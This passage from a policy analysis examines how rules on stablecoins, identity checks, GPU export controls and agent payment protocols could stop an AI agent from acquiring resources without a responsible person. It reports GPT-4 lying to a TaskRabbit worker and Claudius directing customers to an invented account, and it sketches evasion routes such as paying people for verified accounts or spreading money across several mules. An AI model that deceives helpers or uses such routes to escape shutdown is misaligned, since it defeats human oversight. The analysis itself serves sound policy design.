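Another proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), comes from FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC. The law firm Sidley notes that stablecoin issuers would not have to monitor activity in which they take no direct part, such as a payment from a self-custody wallet to a shop. They would still have to understand the risks that their own customers pose.

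The GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027, along with the main rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that this rule leaves money laundering and sanctions to separate rulemaking. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the identification rule to become final in 2027, with compliance required 12 months later. Stablecoin issuers, about 50 of them at first, may therefore not have to run the new identity checks until 2028, though they already have the duties of money transmitters.

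A stablecoin issuer can still stop a payment without knowing who is making it. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders, including orders to freeze coins. Their sanctions duties would also cover transfers between parties they don't know, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). In June 2025, US prosecutors went to court to seize more than $225 million in stablecoins that they linked to investment fraud. But someone would first have to identify the wallet to freeze, and if an agent held its money in Bitcoin, no issuer could freeze it.

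In August, the Treasury also proposed making exchanges share some of the legal responsibility by extending liability under the GENIUS Act to them, which raises new questions about coins issued abroad (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*).

The US has moved the other way on self-custody wallets. FinCEN (2026) announced on 5 October that it was withdrawing a proposal to make financial institutions keep records, verify identities and file reports for certain transactions with these wallets. It gave the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda as one reason. The proposal would have made it harder for the agent to turn its coins into dollars at an exchange, but not to pay the host directly, because a hosting company isn't a financial institution.

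### International and European rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards that most countries' money-laundering laws follow. Since 2019, these standards have covered exchanges and other firms that hold or move cryptocurrency for customers. When such a firm sends a transfer, it must pass on information about the sender and the recipient, a requirement known as the travel rule. Countries may relax the rule for transfers of up to $1,000 or €1,000, well below the American threshold of $3,000.

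Since December 2024, regulated crypto firms in the European Union have had to send names with every transfer, whatever the amount, so an exchange there would have to send them with the agent's $450 payment. When a transfer of more than €1,000 goes to or from a self-custody wallet, the firm must also assess whether its own customer controls that wallet. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires these firms to have a licence, and from July 2027 a new money-laundering regulation will forbid them to keep anonymous accounts.

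The European rules still depend on a regulated firm taking part. If a client in Lisbon pays the agent's wallet directly and the agent pays a host in Warsaw from the same wallet, no crypto firm handles the payments or asks for a name.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

Cloud companies usually ask for a customer's card or bank details for payment, but no general US rule requires them to verify the customer's identity. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have required American providers of rented servers and storage to verify their foreign customers' identities. It also covered foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

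The proposal moved slowly. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the department to write such rules. The department asked for early comments that September. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), it used many of them in the text it published in January 2024. The public comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the department as processing the public comments in December 2025, almost five years after the order.

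Industry groups had objected strongly. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that key terms had no coherent definition and that the department had offered no substantial evidence that the checks would work. Others warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

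*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. A check at sign-up does little against someone using another person's login. This is a good argument against relying on the rule to stop spies, and it applies equally to an agent that steals cloud passwords. The argument is weaker for an agent that rents a server in the ordinary way, because that agent has to open an account and may not have a skilled person to help.

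The proposal had a more basic gap for agents because it covered only foreign customers. It would not have applied to an agent whose American sponsor had lost interest in it.

### The November 2026 rule on GPUs

The Commerce Department later regulated access to computing power through export controls. US law had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but since 2009 the department had held that letting a foreign customer use a computer remotely wasn't an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

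A rule in force since 19 November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), narrows that gap. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provided that much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

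"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $36,500 a day, about 1,500 times the agent's whole budget. Even the network of two million hijacked TV boxes has the power of only about 40 H100s, or 5% of the threshold.

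The rule is still a useful template because it sets a legal threshold for computing power without counting copies. The same 760 chips could run a few dozen copies of a very large model or many thousands of a small one, and the rule would treat both cases alike. The rule also adds up the computing power of data centres that work together as one system, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several buildings.

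The new rule doesn't directly order cloud companies to check identities, but a data centre operator needs to know where its customers and their parent companies are based to tell whether it is over the threshold. Earlier export rules had already pushed companies towards such checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security told chip sellers to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud provider couldn't confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made "rigorous" KYC procedures a condition of certain licensed chip exports to China, to keep unauthorised users from getting remote access. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would let the department regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

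Export law also goes further than most KYC rules in dealing with front companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer to its ultimate owner, wherever the customer operates. But the purpose is to establish the owner's nationality, so a Delaware company that an American set up for an AI agent would raise no concern. If two companies owned each other, as Bayern proposed, the search would lead from one to the other and back without reaching an ultimate owner.

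### GPU marketplaces

GPU marketplaces connect people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them. Neither US nor EU law generally requires these marketplaces to identify renters, so practice varies. Conway Cloud, for example, lets an Automaton log in with its wallet's key.

Commercial incentives explain some of this. A company that bills at the end of the month can lose money to a customer who gives a false name and disappears, as Parks's cloud providers did. A card payment can also be reversed if the cardholder disputes it. Neither can happen when a renter pays in advance with cryptocurrency, so the marketplace has little financial reason to ask for a name. Identity checks are therefore likely to be weakest at the marketplaces that an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet would naturally use.

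A law could require marketplaces to identify anyone who rents more than a certain amount of computing power, but it is hard to find an amount that separates an AI agent from a student. One GPU running continuously for a month uses about 730 GPU-hours, so a monthly limit of 1,000 would exempt both a student and an agent with one GPU each. Lowering the limit to 100 would cover both, but marketplaces would have to check many more customers.

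### How well checks stop people

In the best experiment on front companies, *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as potential clients and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms around the world. The firms didn't ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they didn't ask for any identity documents. Firms reminded of the international rules were no more likely to follow them, which suggests that ignorance of the rules wasn't the main problem. Many countries have tightened their laws since.

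Criminal cases support the same conclusion. Parks deceived two cloud providers for months. FinCEN lists fraudsters, drug traffickers and North Korean IT workers among those who have moved money in stablecoins. The IT workers, who do remote jobs under false identities, are the closest human equivalent of an AI agent that sells its labour online. In June 2025, US prosecutors sought more than $7.74 million allegedly laundered for the North Korean government.

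These cases make checks look less effective than they are, because a person who gives up when a bank asks for a passport never appears in court records. Checks also leave a trail of names, payments and login addresses that investigators can follow later, and Parks eventually went to prison. An agent whose sponsor has died or vanished can't go to prison, so nearly all the benefit of checking it must come from refusing it service at the start.

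The models in AISI's tests failed their identity check in early 2025, but image generators have improved since then, making fake documents harder to reject. FinCEN had already warned in November 2024 that financial institutions were reporting more suspected fraud with AI-generated identity documents. As of late 2026, a check that relies only on a photograph of an ID card deserves little trust.

But a bank can also compare the name, date of birth and ID number with official or credit records, and an invented person should fail that check however good the picture is. Modern passports also have a chip with a digital signature from the government that issued them, which an image generator can't produce. Better forgeries therefore matter most at companies that ask for a picture of an ID but don't check it against records or the chip. Elsewhere, stolen identities are the bigger danger, because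 a real person's details match the records.

### Privacy and people without papers

Every company that checks identities has to store customers' identity data or pay someone else to. In May 2025 the exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers to copy data on about 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents. Such a breach harms the customers and gives criminals real identities they can use to pass checks elsewhere, so adding checks at thousands of small hosting companies could make all the checks less reliable.

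Identity checks also exclude people who have no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank has estimated at about 850 million. FinCEN's proposal makes some allowance for this by letting a person with no street address give that of a relative or another contact. A small hosting company might make no such allowance, because turning away one customer costs it less than investigating.

A check that catches most runaway agents can still do more harm than good if such agents are rare. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of whom are agents with no responsible person, and a new check catches 80 of them but wrongly rejects 1% of everyone else. The company turns away about 10,000 honest customers, or 125 for each agent it catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous an agent is, and most agents tested so far on supporting themselves couldn't pay their own bills.

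### A responsible person for each agent

A narrower approach is to identify the person behind an agent without checking other customers. Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). A person logs in with an existing identity service and issues the agent a digital credential that states who authorised the agent and what it may do. A company that deals with the agent can check the credential without asking for the person's passport again. Payment mandates, which record what an agent may buy, apply a similar idea to shopping.

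Alan Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), suggested giving identifiers to individual running instances of an AI system. This would make copies much easier to count, at least when their operators cooperate. Linking all those identifiers to one person would matter more in practice. A court could then have traced Fortune Cat's 371 child agents to a single creator without working out which child started which.

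A statute could use such credentials to deal with abandoned agents:

> A company may sell computing power to an AI agent only if an identified person or company has accepted responsibility for the agent within the past 90 days.

Under this rule, the lone agent would lose its server within 90 days of its sponsor losing interest, however much money it had. Nobody would need to calculate its income or decide whether a gift counts as revenue. A hobbyist with a harmless agent would have to click a renewal button four or five times a year, which is less trouble than filing accounts. Sponsors would also have a reason to monitor their agents, especially if the law made them pay for any damage.

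The rule is hard to apply because a host often can't tell whether a customer is an agent. An agent could claim to be a person, and unless the host checked everyone, it would have no reason to doubt this. The rule might work best for servers that run for months without a human login, since hosts can measure that. Many ordinary websites also run untouched for months, but their owners could renew in the same way.

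Someone with no money to pay a claim could also accept responsibility for an agent in return for a fee. Insurance would help, though insurers would have to price a risk with very little history. A host in a country without the rule could sell to anyone, so an agent with enough money would have good reason to move there before its 90 days ran out.

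## Agents that are authorised to buy and sell

A plain ban on resource acquisition by AI systems would prohibit agentic commerce, in which AI agents buy and sell with a person's or firm's permission. An agent that takes payments for a shop acquires money, and one that rents a server for an afternoon to test a customer's code acquires computing power. Requiring a responsible person for each agent would still allow this trade. The red line agreed in Beijing also allows it, because it prohibits only "unduly" increasing a system's power.

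Large companies are preparing for agents to buy and sell. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of open technical rules for purchases by agents. The protocol had more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords.

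A partner may never process a payment, though, so the number of partners is weak evidence of how much agents buy. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, Google still places purchases that users fully delegate to agents "in the near future", and the sample programs use simulated payment companies. For purchases with no human watching, a ban might therefore affect companies' plans more than their current sales.

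### One pair of shoes under Google's protocol

AP2 relies on mandates, signed digital documents that record what a user has allowed an agent to do. In the documentation's worked example, an agent buys a pair of gold trainers for $199 without the user approving the final basket:

1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of the trainers, in one size, from one shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200, payable only to that shop.
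2. A screen with no language model behind it shows both mandates to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. They expire after an hour, and only an agent holding a particular secret key can use them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed list of its contents and the price.
4. The agent signs final versions of both mandates and sends the payment one to the company that holds the user's card details. That company checks the amount and the shop, then issues a payment token for this purchase.
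5. The shop checks the basket against what the user approved, and its payment processor takes the money.
6. The shop and the processor each send back a signed receipt.

The timestamps in the example show the agent signing the final payment mandate 13 seconds after the user's mandates were created, and the checkout mandate six seconds later.

If the user complains that the wrong shoes arrived, the card network can compare the mandates with the receipts. AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, leaves others to decide who bears the loss. In the variant that this example uses, the company providing the agent signs the user's mandates itself after the user approves, so shops have to trust that the company asked for approval.

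AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions on a web page from taking over an agent, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on ordinary code at the shop and the card company to enforce the limits. A hijacked agent in this example could buy the trainers after the user had stopped wanting them, but it couldn't send $200 to a stranger.

The $200 limit applies to each payment, however, and a hijacked agent might try to use the same mandate twice. The specification forbids this but relies mainly on the non-AI part of the agent's own software to prevent it. Payment companies may reject the second attempt but don't have to.

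AP2 also limits only an agent's spending. An agent could run the shop in the example too, and no mandate would cover the money it received.

### Paying without a mandate

x402, a payment system that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in 2025, works without a mandate. When a program requests a weather forecast, for example, the server replies with a price and a wallet address. The program signs a stablecoin payment, repeats the request and gets the forecast. The program needs no account with the seller, and the price can be a fraction of a cent.

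The seller checks that the payment is valid but doesn't check whether a person allowed it. Unless the owner's software adds another limit, the agent can spend whatever is in the wallet. An abandoned agent could therefore pay as easily as a supervised one. An owner who wants more control can combine x402 with AP2, and Google has published a sample purchase that uses AP2's mandates and pays through x402.

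The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released in September 2025, initially involved the shopper more closely. The shopper confirms an order in ChatGPT, and Stripe issues a payment token that works only at the chosen shop and up to a set amount. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops check a digital signature to help them tell approved agents from unknown bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents their own card tokens, so banks can see when an agent is paying.

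Eco treats these schemes mostly as parts of one system. AP2 and Visa's protocol handle permission, OpenAI and Stripe's protocol handles checkout, and cards or x402 move the money. For a regulator, the main difference is that a card payment can be traced to a bank's customer, while an x402 payment may be traceable only to a wallet.

### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a seller by having it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

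Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It lost the most money on metal cubes, which it sold for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that 99% of the customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius could change a failing strategy, as METR's definition of ARA requires, but it failed to maintain the change.

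Claudius had little independence in other respects. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and restocked the fridge, and Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails. The two companies could have stopped the business by not delivering the next order.

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which used newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to its chart of combined profits from San Francisco, New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

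A second agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also miscalculated, telling Claudius that revenue of $2,649.20 was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, when the gap was $12,350.80.

The agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law. Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It mistook a vote on the chief executive agent's name for an election to the job and announced that an employee had won. Anthropic's overseers had to take back control. In a separate test, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving away its entire stock.

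Claudius could not pay suppliers in this phase, so a human had to approve every purchase. Anthropic does not report the models' inference costs for either phase, and people did all the physical work. The agent therefore may not have covered its own running costs, even in weeks when the shop made a profit.

### The 2026 shop and café

The office vending machine was still running in 2026, and there were others at OpenAI and xAI, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Andon Labs had also opened larger businesses, whose accounts show more clearly how far these agents are from supporting themselves.

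Luna, an agent using Claude, runs Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Luna started with $100,000 and a company credit card. By September 2026 it had $60,000 left, and revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April. Within about a month, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that much of this went on one-time setup costs. Mona also wasted money on items such as 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona lost track of earlier orders once they no longer fitted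 in the text the model could consider at one time.

Mona also found less obvious sources of income. One customer paid $952 for 300 vouchers to give away free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry renamed after it for three months, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But business had slowed by November, when the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti's (2026) *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, before wages, rent or coffee.

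Accounts differ on how independent these agents are. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers. The SFGate reporter found that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. For example, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and humans reviewed and carried out the decision. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) says Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

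Andon Labs can stop either business. It formally employs Luna's staff, and Luna told Sherwood News that the company handles all of Luna's computing. Another of its agents, Vendo, refused when a *Fortune* employee asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. The employee was a customer, and a shop would be useless if any customer could close it. It would be much more worrying if Vendo refused the same request from Andon Labs.

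More businesses of this kind may follow. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents with access to email, phones and banking.

### A shop agent that pays for its own server

Suppose a later model runs a shop that has $40 a day left after paying for stock, rent and wages. The agent spends $24 on its own running costs, including a server that it renews without asking, and the owner gets the other $16. After 90 days, the agent would meet the draft test for self-funding, but the owner could still stop it easily by closing the bank account, ending the lease or wiping the server.

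Making a profit removes one safeguard, which is that the shop will run out of money. Andon Market used up $40,000 in about five months. At that rate, if Andon Labs forgot about the shop, the remaining $60,000 would run out in less than eight months, and Luna would be unable to continue. A profitable shop has no such deadline, so somebody has to be paying attention and decide to stop it.

One option for lawmakers who want to permit the shop but not the lone agent is to require a named principal, the person or firm the agent acts for. Andon Market's website carries a message signed "Luna, Owner", but Andon Labs' founders signed the lease, so a customer with a complaint would have a company to sue. A name is useful after something goes wrong, but it doesn't prove that the person is supervising the agent, or even that the name is real, as Charles Parks's many accounts showed.

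**A spending cap** limits the cost of mistakes. It works however many copies an agent starts, as long as one payment company adds up all their spending. But running an agent costs little compared with ordinary shopping. The $200 limit for the trainers would cover all the costs of the $24-a-day agent for eight days, or just its $4-a-day server for 50 days. A cap low enough to prevent this would be too low to buy the trainers, and it would not limit how much an agent could earn and save.

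A purpose limit works well when the user can list the items to buy, but less well for an agent that manages a business. Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the operational details itself. Renting more computing power or starting a second agent to deal with suppliers could serve that purpose. A narrower instruction would prevent this, but it might also have ruled out selling the coffee vouchers, one of Mona's better ideas.

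Requiring an agent to return its profits to its owner would make growth harder. If the shop agent has to hand over its $16 surplus every evening, it can't save the $50 it needs to start another copy in the earlier example. This restricts copying without anyone having to count copies. But an agent could buy a second server before the evening transfer and record it as a business expense. The rule also wouldn't distinguish an honest shop from a fraudulent one, because a criminal owner would also want to collect the profits.

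Revocable authority is the most relevant of these distinctions, because the main worry about the lone agent is that nobody will stop it. However, Google recommends that the shopping agent's own software provide the controls for managing active mandates, which is a poor place for them if the agent is misbehaving. The user could still ask the bank to cancel the card, but that wouldn't affect money in a self-custody wallet, and a right to cancel does nothing if the owner never uses it.

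An agent could meet all five conditions with nobody supervising it. AP2 lets a user approve repeated payments without setting a total budget, a maximum number of payments or an expiry date, although Google recommends short expiry times. Suppose the shop's owner approves payments of up to $5 a day to a hosting company, with no end date, then takes another job and stops reading the shop's messages. The owner is known, the payments have a cap and a purpose, the mandate can be cancelled, and the profits still go to the owner's account, so the agent could continue for years because everything would appear to be in order.

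A total budget would help somewhat. The example in AP2's documentation is $1,000, which would pay for a $4-a-day server for 250 days. A compulsory expiry date would deal with the owner's inattention more directly, especially if renewal required a fingerprint instead of a click, which the agent might be able to make itself. A law could require renewal every 90 days, as in the earlier draft rule on responsible persons, although an owner could still renew without checking anything.

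For a real business, a missed renewal shouldn't stop everything at once. A café whose owner was in hospital would still need to pay its staff and suppliers, so the law might first block only new orders and new servers. AP2 already lets a seller refuse to proceed until the user returns and approves the purchase, and a hosting company could require this approval before renewing a server. But a host that accepts x402 payments may never see a mandate, so the law would have to require it to ask for one.

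## People hired or persuaded to act for agents

If a new server requires a person's approval, an agent can still get one by finding someone willing to approve it. People can also pass identity checks, sign leases, collect parcels or hold bank accounts for an agent. Some agents already rely on such help. The OpenLife researchers, for example, opened accounts for their agents.

The definition of ARA is awkward here because it requires an agent to manage without human help. Taken literally, it excludes an agent that pays a stranger to open its bank account, even though that agent now depends less on its sponsor. A threshold should instead treat labour that an agent finds and pays for as a resource it has acquired, like a rented server, as long as the agent could replace a helper who quit.

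### The TaskRabbit worker and the CAPTCHA

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, ARC Evals (later METR) had the model hire a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much of the work the researchers did.

The model couldn't process images, so it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The researchers prompted it to hire someone to open an account for it at 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher described each page to it in text, then typed and clicked as it directed.

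The model wrote the job description, offered $20, chose a worker from the site's list and sent the worker the login details to use. The worker opened the account within minutes. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate it to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that plan with the reasoning that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

The model then sent the worker a screenshot, and the worker solved the puzzle. A second puzzle followed, and the worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, so it replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before returning to the login page, and by then the puzzle had expired. The researchers ended the test there, so the model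 never got into the account.

The test is good evidence that a 2023 model could deceive a helper in a chat, because nobody told the model to lie. It is weak evidence that the model could have found a helper by itself, because the prompt suggested hiring someone and a researcher suggested going back to the worker. The model's own plan was to use another copy of itself, which would have failed because the copy couldn't see the puzzle either. The worker had also already billed for the hour, so both solutions cost nothing beyond the tip.

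### RentAHuman's jobs and clients

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people without pretending to be human. Agents can connect to it through software, and human clients can use its web pages. According to the site's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, the client describes the task, the place and the proof required, then chooses a worker. The site holds the payment in escrow, where neither side can spend it, and releases it when the client approves the proof.

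The site advertises far more jobs than are known to have been completed. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 public listings on 20 February. Clients had marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded. Some people may have worked without being recorded or paid. One of the researchers applied for a job to follow an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the client never accepted the application.

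The German newspaper *Die Zeit* reached a harsher conclusion, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). A researcher downloaded the site's unprotected data and found zero bookings on every profile, and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and is retelling the newspaper's work, so its account needs some caution. The site handles direct bookings separately from advertised jobs, so people could have completed a few advertised jobs even if no profile had a booking.

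In *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company by Y Combinator, one of its backers, founder Alexander Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly revenue within two weeks. Artificial Studio says workers were paying $10 a month for a "verification" service. Two thousand such subscriptions would account for all that revenue, even if no agent had hired anyone. The company now describes live projects, including a laundromat managed by an AI, and claims more than 787,000 profiles on its front page, which doesn't give the number of completed jobs.

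It is also hard to tell how many clients were agents. In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through the software connections. Some of those accounts posted jobs less than a minute apart, which suggests automation, but a person could have written a program to post them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 clients as human, including all 99 that had used software.

By 31 May, the labels had changed. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Clients had already cancelled 531 of the 981. Removing advertisements and other entries that weren't tasks left 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled as coming from humans and 72 as coming from agents or bots. Those 72 came from only 20 display names. The public data don't show whether anyone did the work or got paid.

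When a client's purpose is visible, a business often seems to be behind the agent. *Wired* reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for $5 an hour, but no bot contacted him. He then applied for jobs, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI startup. When Rogers hesitated, Adi sent ten messages in 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

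Agents have had little success on older sites too. CDO Magazine (2026) reported in April that Upwork's chief executive had seen small numbers of agents try to hire freelancers, but that the agents could not yet open accounts or post jobs. Better models will probably manage both. So far, these sites show that agents can advertise for human help, but provide almost no evidence that an agent without a sponsor has obtained any.

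### The price of a verified account

Some of the advertised jobs would be very useful to such an agent. Mehta and Deshkumar found a listing that offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Other clients paid $3 to $5 for cryptocurrency exchange registrations that included an identity check. One offered $60 an hour for someone to take another person's place in job interviews and daily meetings.

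A verified account priced at $150 would cost as much as running the $24-a-day agent for about six days. A hired person has the real face and passport that AISI's models lacked when they failed their identity check. The check then correctly records the identity of the hired person, who won't be the one controlling the money.

The agent still has to pay the helper. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who joined RentAHuman, reports that the site handles payments through ordinary cards and bank transfers. An agent with only a cryptocurrency wallet would therefore need to use someone else's account to hire a person to open one for it. But 13 of the 303 listings in February quoted prices in cryptocurrency, and some clients arranged payment outside the site.

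### Donations after a ten-minute chat

An agent without money could try to persuade people to help for free. AISI had tested this only on simulated people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested it with real people and small sums of real money in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years, and paid them £140 an hour. They randomly assigned 2,888 online participants to chat by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, as a control, with an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The model had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the chat, which typically lasted ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to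 the charity.

People who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's estimated effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimated difference between the two, 14.7 pence, is more precise, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

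The canvassers had to type their messages and couldn't paste in prepared text, which may have put them at a disadvantage. In a related experiment on political opinions, an AI restricted to messages of human length and speed did no better than coached elite debaters. AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can supply, and an agent that wants to borrow someone's passport has fewer persuasive facts to offer. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than taking a legal risk for a stranger.

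When the researchers offered participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect from the AI or the canvassers. That would matter much more to an agent that needs someone to keep an account open for months than to one that needs a single identity check.

An agent can also afford many refusals. Suppose a ten-minute chat costs it 10 cents and only one person in 1,000 agrees to open an account. The agent then spends $100 per helper, less than the $150 in the listing. It would still have to reach a thousand people without their email provider or social network blocking it.

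### What money mules show about hired helpers

The closest human precedent is the money mule, a person who moves criminal money through their own bank account for somebody else. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that mules are scarcer than stolen passwords. A bank can usually reverse a transfer from a hacked account, so the thief needs someone to turn the money into cash or another form that the bank can't recover. When the bank reverses the transfer, the mule has already sent the money on and owes the bank that amount.

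The FBI divides money mules into three groups. Unwitting mules believe they have a real job or are helping a romantic partner. Witting mules ignore obvious signs of crime, such as a warning from their bank. Complicit mules know what they are doing and may open several accounts or recruit others. An agent could use all three, and a model that can keep a friendly conversation going for weeks seems well suited to finding unwitting mules.

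Banks find mules by looking for accounts that receive large sums and empty quickly, or by tracing a transfer after a victim complains. The mule's name is on the account, so mules are much easier to find than the people who recruit them. In a 2023 operation, the European police agency Europol and its partners identified 10,759 mules but only 474 recruiters, and arrested 1,013 people.

These methods should work against an agent that steals, but they would probably miss one that sells honest work, because its customers would have no reason to complain and its account would look like a small business's. The agent's main problem would be that the helper who holds the account could empty or close it. The agent couldn't sue, so it would be wise to spread its money across several people's accounts, which would also make the agent harder for an investigator to stop.

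### When the helper is liable

A helper's liability depends mainly on what the helper knew. Under US money-laundering law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the money came from some kind of crime or was wilfully blind to it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed wilful blindness from criminal law, the Supreme Court limited it to people who believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. The UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 is stricter and requires only suspicion.

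Suppose an agent asks a worker to receive $2,000, keep 10% and forward the rest without mentioning it to the bank. If the money is stolen, a worker who had a real suspicion and went ahead could be guilty in the UK. An American prosecutor would need more, such as a message in which the worker told the agent not to explain where the money came from.

If the money came from honest work, handling it isn't money laundering, even when the client is software. The worker may still commit fraud by telling the bank that nobody else will control the account. Most of the help a law-abiding lone agent needs, such as collecting a parcel or signing for a delivery, would be legal.

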